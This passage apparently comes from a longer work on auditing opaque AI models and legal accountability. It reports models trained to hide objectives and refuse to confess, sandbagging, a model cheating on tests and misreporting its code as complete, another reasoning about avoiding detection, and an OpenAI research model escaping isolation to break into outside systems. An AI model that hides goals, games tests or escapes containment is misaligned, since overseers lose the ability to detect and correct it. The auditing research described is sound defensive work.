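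A company that offers an explanation as a reason to trust its model should say how often the explanation method fails and which behaviours it doesn't cover. It should also test whether the explanation helps people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. A survey showing that customers find the explanation helpful would not be enough, since people gave their highest ratings to explanations from a model that hadn't produced the answers.

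## What can an auditor establish about a model no one can fully read?

People who can't judge a model's answers may rely on an auditor, someone who examines the model for problems. The auditor may work for the developer, a government or an independent organisation. In experiments, auditors have uncovered some behaviours that other researchers had hidden in a model, but missed many others. How much they find depends on what they can see and how well their tools work.

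### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the parameters and activations and train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probability of each token. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

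| Access | What auditors can do with it | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Run test sets and search for prompts that cause failures | What the model does on the inputs they tried |
| Token probabilities | Measure how close the model came to a different answer | How likely some unseen failures are |
| Activations and parameters | Train probes, change activations, trace circuits | What information the model holds and whether it uses it |
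| Finetuning | Train the model further on a task | Whether it has an ability it wasn't showing |
| Training data and records | Search the data and read the developer's test results | Where a behaviour may have come from and what the developer already knew |

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, not a level above it. An auditor with every parameter still can't look up what data the model learned from, and one with all the training records may have no way to run the model.

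### Are queries enough?

Outside auditors of the leading private models had mostly had black-box access when Casper and colleagues argued that such access is too little for a rigorous audit. No one can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they often miss failures that ordinary test sets don't cover. A model can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased.

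An auditor who can test only the finished product can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effect of the filters around it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 100 of 1,000 test prompts, and a filter blocks 98 of those answers. The auditor will see two failures, the same number they might see from a much safer model with no filter. They would not know that the model would be dangerous if the developer offered it without the filter.

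*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least include queries. Queries test the actual system, are easy to repeat, work whatever is inside it and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, since some models can recognise a test. But it doesn't settle when auditors need more than queries, so it doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues.

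Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors deeper access, since anyone who copies a model's parameters can run the model, and its training methods may be trade secrets. But the risk of theft is a better argument for controlling access than for refusing it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they want without letting them copy the parameters, which in their comparison allows every technique that full white-box access does. They also suggest secure research sites and legal agreements. These measures would cost money, and a developer that hosts the analysis might be able to see what the auditor is looking for.

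Google made a broader objection in 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google is partly right about source code, because the code that trains a neural network doesn't show what the network learned, but that is a reason to give auditors the parameters as well.

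Access also does little good without tools that work. The features an autoencoder finds can change when someone rewords a prompt, and a plausible description of an activation can contain false details. Researchers have tested what auditors can do with such tools by giving the auditors models with secrets that the researchers already knew.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. They also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. They then asked teams who didn't know the objective to audit the model, using methods that included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

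*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adds that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

With only four teams, this is fairly weak evidence that access mattered. If access made no difference and one team failed, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. But the explanation is plausible, since training data can show an auditor directly what the model was taught. Outsiders rarely see this data. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models received few records beyond model cards, which are short summaries.

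One technique in the experiment was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as the assistant may still reveal it in another role. The technique requires no access to the model's activations.

AI agents have since audited the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English descriptions, were better at finding the root cause of its misalignment than agents with other tools. They could succeed without the training data, and the researchers hadn't trained the autoencoder on that data either. Access to a model's internals may therefore partly make up for missing records.

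### Fifty-six models to audit

A tool that works on one model may fail on another. Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered every user, some invented citations about AI safety, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy.

The researchers taught each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which worked better. Combining the behaviours, teaching methods and confession training methods gave 56 models.

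The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools, or 896 per set. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with some of these tool sets.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
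|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The user's next message, written by the audited model, with prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's answer, written by a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
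| Activations changed to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools count as black-box because they don't use activations, but they need more control than an ordinary chat window gives. For example, to have a model continue raw text, the auditor must remove the formatting that shows who is speaking. An outsider who can only use a company's chatbot may not be able to do this. Two audits called "black-box" can therefore differ quite a lot in what they could have found.

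White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to an average of 46.9% with the five white-box tools. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered its success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

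Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed towards AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 audits with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Other models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour, but having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

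The agent often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers, then presented it as a complete solution. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. The tool for making models more honest often led them to confess to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

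A more capable agent would probably use the tools better, so the success rates may understate what auditors can do now. But the test was easier than a real audit in some ways, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses per audit. Someone who ran all 16 ordinary chat audits of the model that was sceptical of regulation would have had 160 guesses, at least 150 of them wrong, and would still have had to work out which to believe. Every model in the benchmark also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would suspect a model that had none.

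Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models might also be unusually easy to audit because each learned one behaviour from narrow training. If a behaviour arose gradually from a mixture of data, its traces might be harder to find.

### Neurons as an auditor's tool

Shone and Dunlap tested whether an auditor could use a model's own neurons instead of training another tool. They chose neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the output, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but trained classifiers were usually better at detecting harmful text.

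An auditor who has good labelled examples of a problem should therefore usually train a classifier. Auditors often don't have such examples, because they don't yet know what the problem is. Neurons are more useful at that stage, since the auditor can look for ones that seem worrying without collecting labels first.

Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that find a hidden behaviour by comparing a finetuned model's parameters with the original's. An auditor needs the parameters of both versions. An outside auditor could get these for open models, or from K2-Horizon's published checkpoints, but would need the company's permission for Claude or ChatGPT.

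### What internal evidence has added

Internal evidence is most valuable when it reveals something that behavioural tests missed. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the model misbehaved in new ways after researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite auditing games in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose.

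Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives further examples. During safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, descriptions of the models' activations suggested that the models sometimes believed they were being tested without saying so. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Its output alone might not have shown whether it was trying to hide what it had done.

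In these two examples, the internal evidence changed how researchers should interpret behaviour they could already see, by lowering their confidence in good test results and suggesting a motive for cheating. Researchers had also noticed Opus 4.6's habit of answering in the wrong language before the descriptions helped them find its cause. It is much rarer for researchers to use internal tools to find a harmful behaviour that no behavioural test could have found. The AI regulation case isn't an example of this, because black-box tools worked better there than the autoencoder did.

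That may change if models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards monitoring activations and investigating incidents.

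Most of the Claude examples come from Anthropic, which also built the model and the tools. Outsiders can test the same kind of autoencoder on open models, because Anthropic released the training code and several trained versions. But outsiders can't repeat the audits of Claude without access to its activations, so they have to trust Anthropic's choice of examples.

### What release decisions rest on

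Companies release models that no one has fully read. They rely mostly on behavioural tests, but they also restrict what a model can do and monitor what it does. They publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's system cards also draw on evidence from the model's internals.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate protections for research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model can move to the next stage only after it and its safeguards pass a safety review.

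- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it, because it considers present alignment methods too weak to prevent harm by themselves.
- Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of earlier coding work.
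- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and reviews the alerts from staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. 日本時事新聞 also reports that another agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the agent. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give that order, though OpenAI also says work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

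A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough. Google DeepMind's paper describes two ways to make one for a misaligned model. One is to argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm even if it tries (an inability argument), and the other is to argue that the safeguards would prevent the harm if it tried (a control argument).

Neither an inability argument nor a control argument requires a complete explanation of the model, but both depend on claims that are hard to establish. Auditors making an inability argument have to be confident that they have elicited the model's full abilities, and the argument gets harder to make as models become more capable. A control argument requires them to show that the monitoring would catch harmful actions in time, including ones the developer didn't expect.

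Some safeguards are hard to include in either argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses a training method that reduces a model's incentive to cheat in ways an overseer wouldn't notice. The method helps most when nobody would notice the cheating, so evidence that it has worked is hard to collect.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can easily be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new and complicated behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

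### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can do this when a provider's documents haven't settled whether the provider is following the rules, or to investigate systemic risks from the most powerful models. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

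The Commission can request access through an API, which lets one program query another, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. The wording seems broad enough to cover parameters and activations, but the Act's article on evaluations doesn't name them. An evaluation limited to an API and source code could miss what an auditor might find in the parameters.

It also matters which models an audit covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company intends to meet its duties under the EU Act and a Californian law, covers models the company has released. In some cases it also covers models used only internally, for risks from getting around oversight. OpenAI didn't plan to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so an audit limited to public products would not have examined that model.

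### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds such a behaviour 58% of the time when there is one, like the agent with the best tool in AuditBench. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = 0.042 / 0.942 ≈ 4.5%

where p is the starting chance and d is the detection rate. The audit has cut the risk by slightly more than half. With the average detection rate for AuditBench's hardest models, 22.2%, the chance falls only from 10% to about 8%.

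A second audit would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With a detection rate of 58% per audit, two clean results would reduce the chance of a hidden behavior to about 1.9%. But auditors who use the same tools tend to miss the same things. In AuditBench, the agent with ordinary chat identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in 17. With material from Petri, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41. Using a different tool can therefore be more useful than repeating the same audit.

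Internal tools can also create false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, which Barez and colleagues list among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. For example, a developer might show that it found and suppressed a feature linked to deception, but the model could still deceive people in another way. Someone who saw the feature suppressed might be more reassured than someone who had only read test results, without having much more reason to be.

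Casper and colleagues argue that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A detection rate would also help, but researchers can measure one only for behaviours they already know about, usually because they planted them. They cannot measure it for problems that arose in ordinary training and that nobody has found.

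## Who answers for an output that no one can explain?

A clean audit is little use to someone a model has already harmed. That person may want a reason for a decision, such as why a bank refused a loan. To get compensation, they usually have to prove in court what caused the harm, and often who was at fault. Technical opacity makes reasons and proof hard to get, because even the developer may not have them. Regulators and the public also want to know how the developer built and tested the model. The obstacle there is mainly institutional opacity, since the developer has the records and decides whether to share them.

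### The right to an explanation in Europe

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, but the score it sent her was very good. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that this account was wrong. The court's expert thought she should get the formula, the value Dun & Bradstreet had assigned her on each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check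 the company's answer.

The CJEU ruled that she had a right to learn the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. For a score like this one, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different facts about her would have changed the result.

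By this standard, a lender could hand over all 379 billion of K2-Horizon's parameters without explaining anything. A fluent story about the decision wouldn't be enough either, unless it matched what the model did.

The ruling deals better with institutional opacity. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. But a regulator who gets full access to a language model this way still has to work out why the model gave its answer.

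The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023, the CJEU decided that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The rule probably still applies to a lender whose loan officer approves a model's recommendations in seconds, but it might not apply if the officer often overrules the model.

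Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies when a company bases an important decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final choice. The affected person can ask the company for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the EU Court of Justice's standard for a meaningful explanation should apply here too.

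Article 86 of the AI Act seems to be in force already, but a refused borrower probably can't rely on it until the end of 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 86 on the general start date of 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only systems classed as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the classification rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that include credit assessment.

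Some systems could stay exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. A private company's system that was already on the market on that date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that this gives companies a reason to launch early. Whether a product built on a language model stays exempt could depend on whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant change.

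### Refusal notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B requires these reasons to be specific and to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

Lenders can do this easily with a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. The regulation's official commentary suggests comparing the applicant with people who barely passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for existing debt, where those people average 45, and 40 points for income, where they average 55. If the other shortfalls are smaller, the lender gives debt and income as the principal reasons. It doesn't have to explain why debt counts against people. A language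 model has no separate points for debt and income, so the lender can't do this calculation with one.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned lenders that they couldn't excuse themselves by calling their technology too complicated or opaque to understand, as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. The bureau withdrew that guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), in May 2025. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which appears to remain in force, tells lenders who use AI not to pick a reason from the bureau's sample form if it doesn't accurately describe why they refused credit.

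*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes another circular, numbered 2026-03, from May 2026. Its reported content is so close to that of the withdrawn 2022-03 that the two may have been mixed up. Either way, the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation, so it doesn't depend on any of these circulars.

### A loan refused with a language model's help

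Suppose someone applies for a loan and sends payslips, bank statements and a letter about a gap in employment. A language model reads the file and recommends refusal, mainly because of a missed payment. A loan officer who nearly always follows the model's advice signs the refusal.

In the EU, the lender would have to tell the applicant which personal data it used and how they led to the refusal. In the US, it would have to give the principal reasons. The easiest way to give them is to copy the model's explanation into the letter. But the experiments with hints showed that models often leave out what changed their answer, so the lender would have no good evidence that the missed payment affected the decision.

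The lender could get better evidence by changing one fact in the file at a time and rerunning the model, which is close to what the CJEU suggested. Since rewording a prompt can also change the answer, the lender should try each change with several wordings. With 20 wordings, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Change to the file | Runs that recommend refusal |
|---|---|
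| None | 18 of 20 |
| Monthly income raised from €2,100 to €2,500 | 6 of 20 |
| Credit card debt of €4,000 removed | 8 of 20 |
| Missed payment removed | 17 of 20 |
| Applicant's name changed | 18 of 20 |

Income and card debt strongly affected the model's recommendation, while the missed payment had almost no effect. The model's explanation was wrong, and the lender should give income and debt as its reasons. The lender could add that the model would probably have recommended approval at an income of €2,500.

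Such a test can still miss two facts that matter only in combination. A file with 40 facts has 780 pairs as well as the 40 single facts, so testing them all with 20 wordings each would take 16,400 runs. At 3,000 tokens per run and $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $50, which is affordable for a disputed case but perhaps not for every refusal. A changed payslip may also contradict the bank statements, in which case the model might be reacting to the contradiction. The test also covers only the facts someone thinks to change. If spelling mistakes in the letter had contributed to the refusal, the table would not show it.

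The lender also needs to keep the exact prompt and still have access to the same version of the model. If the developer retires that version before the applicant complains, nobody can repeat the test.

Looking inside the model would add little at present. Attribution graphs often explain little even for prompts far simpler than a loan file, and a lender using a commercial model usually can't see its activations. Shapley values could suggest which facts to change first, but the lender would still have to test those changes.

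If the lender used the language model only to extract facts and made the decision with a scorecard, the reasons for the decision would come straight from the scorecard. This approach would be in line with Rudin's argument for readable models.

### Developer, adapter and user

In this example, the lender must give the explanation, though it may know the least about the model. The developer has the parameters and training records. Another company, the adapter, may have finetuned the model or written its instructions for assessing a file.

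The AI Act moves some responsibility to whoever puts a model to a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into one for judging creditworthiness takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The original provider must supply information and reasonable technical access, and the Omnibus added fines for not doing so. But as adopted in 2024, the Act lifted this duty if the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer could therefore avoid it with a sentence in its terms, leaving the company that adapted the system to explain a model it can't examine. The rules apply to credit systems from December 2027.

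The companies can sometimes trace a problem by testing different combinations of parts. Suppose a developer updates its model at about the same time as an adapter rewrites its prompt, and the lender then finds that the system misreads far more files than before.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% misread | 2% misread |
| New model | 2% misread | 12% misread |

Together, the two changes add 11 percentage points. Either change adds one point if it comes first and ten if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 5.5 points, the average of the two. The changes therefore contributed equally, but that doesn't settle who was at fault. The developer may never have seen the adapter's prompt, while the adapter could have tested the new model before using it. If the developer changed the model without notice, the adapter has a much better defence. The lender may share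 the blame if its staff stopped checking the files.

This requires access to the old model, which the developer controls, but it doesn't require knowing why the new model and prompt work so badly together.

### Proving cause in court

Courts can also find that a design caused harm without knowing the mechanism. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4 of every 1,000 conversations about some medical problem, and a version with an extra safeguard does so in 1 of 1,000. If the safeguard never makes a harmless conversation dangerous, the share of dangerous conversations that it would have prevented is

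(4 − 1) / 4 = 75%

In an ordinary civil case, the injured person has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If their conversation was typical, 75% is enough to show that the missing safeguard made the difference. American courts have accepted similar arguments in cases about drugs and chemicals, using studies of how often people fall ill with and without exposure. The injured person must also show that they acted on the advice and that doing so harmed them, but neither depends on what happened inside the model.

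This reasoning works less well for one-off failures. If a model has given a particular answer only once, there is no rate to compare. A lawyer could rerun the conversation many times, but would need the right version of the model and the user's full history.

The arguments in *Raine v. OpenAI* also mostly concern matters other than the model's internal mechanism. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger. OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that any harm resulted from misuse it could not have foreseen. Conversation logs, test results and internal messages are likely to be more useful for settling these claims than a diagram of the model's circuits. OpenAI holds much of this evidence, so institutional opacity can make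 fault harder to prove as well as obstruct public disclosure.

### Does liability need an explanation?

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, which is often the hardest part of a case when nobody can explain why a model failed. They still have to show that the model's output caused the harm and, in most product cases, that the product was defective.

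The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove that a product was defective and caused harm. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both, if the injured person shows they are likely. According to the directive's preamble, people don't have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is difficult. These presumptions shift part of the difficulty caused by technical opacity to the company, which can try to rebut them.

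If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The developer and adapter must then settle their shares between themselves, and they are usually better able than the injured person to run the necessary tests.

The directive wouldn't help the refused borrower, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI.

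A common argument for strict liability is that a developer who has to pay for every failure will look for the causes, or hold the model back until it fails less often. But developers may also hold back useful models, or pay for harm that users could have avoided at lower cost. Insurance can spread the cost, and an insurer doesn't need to know why a model fails, but it needs a good estimate of how often. If a serious failure costs $100,000 and happens once in a million uses, the expected cost is 10 cents per use. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would make the expected cost $30 per use. An insurer with no better evidence would find it very hard to set a price.

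American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that standard insurance policies already leave significant gaps in cover, and that the number of American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. ChatGPT didn't exist until late 2022, so that growth started from very few cases.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual study led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. It covers the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

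| Edition | Developers scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But 40 is still a low score for information that developers mostly already have. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

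Companies that sell mainly to other businesses are more open. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four such companies averaged around five times as many points as the other nine on the resources used to build their models. IBM's score pulls that average up, but business customers also have reasons to demand documents before they sign a contract. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, finished in the middle. The paper suggests that large companies may want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top.

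The index measures what companies publish, not how well anyone understands their models. A developer could score 100 and be unable to explain any of its model's answers. Its disclosures would still help an auditor who needs to know what data went into the model or which tests the developer ran.

The EU now requires some disclosure from developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

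| Who gets it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Regulators, on request | Technical documents covering the model's design, size, training process, data sources, computing power, energy use and test results |
| Companies that build on the model | Information about its abilities and limits, and how to integrate it |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

Developers who release a model under a free and open licence don't have to provide the documents to regulators or other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. Regulators have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public will see much less than regulators do.

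These duties, like the Commission's power to evaluate models, reduce institutional opacity, but none requires an explanation of the model's mechanisms. They also give the refused borrower nothing directly, so the borrower has to ask the lender. The documents for companies that build on a model could help the lender indirectly, for instance if they state that the model often misreads tables in scanned bank statements.

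### Banks and model-risk rules

In April 2026, three federal regulators issued new guidance on how US banks should check the models they rely on. It replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter set of principles. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It isn't enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI but had not yet done so in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

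As a result, the guidance covers a statistical scorecard but not a language model that replaces it, even though the scorecard is much easier to check. Regulation B requires the bank to give accurate reasons in both cases.

A bank can choose to apply the same principles to a language model, but some are harder to follow than others. Checking that a model is conceptually sound normally means examining its assumptions and the reasons for its design. With a scorecard, staff can check whether each factor makes sense and has a reasonable number of points. They can examine a language model's prompt, the documents it receives and the developer's test results, but not the rule it uses to weigh debt against income. If the bank buys the model from another company, it may not know what data the developer used.

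Checking a model's predictions against later outcomes is easier than explaining them, since it doesn't require looking inside the model. But a bank learns only whether the people it lent to repay their loans. If a model wrongly rejects 100 people who would have repaid, the repayment records won't show it. To find those mistakes, the bank would have to review a sample of rejections by hand or lend to some of the people the model rejected.
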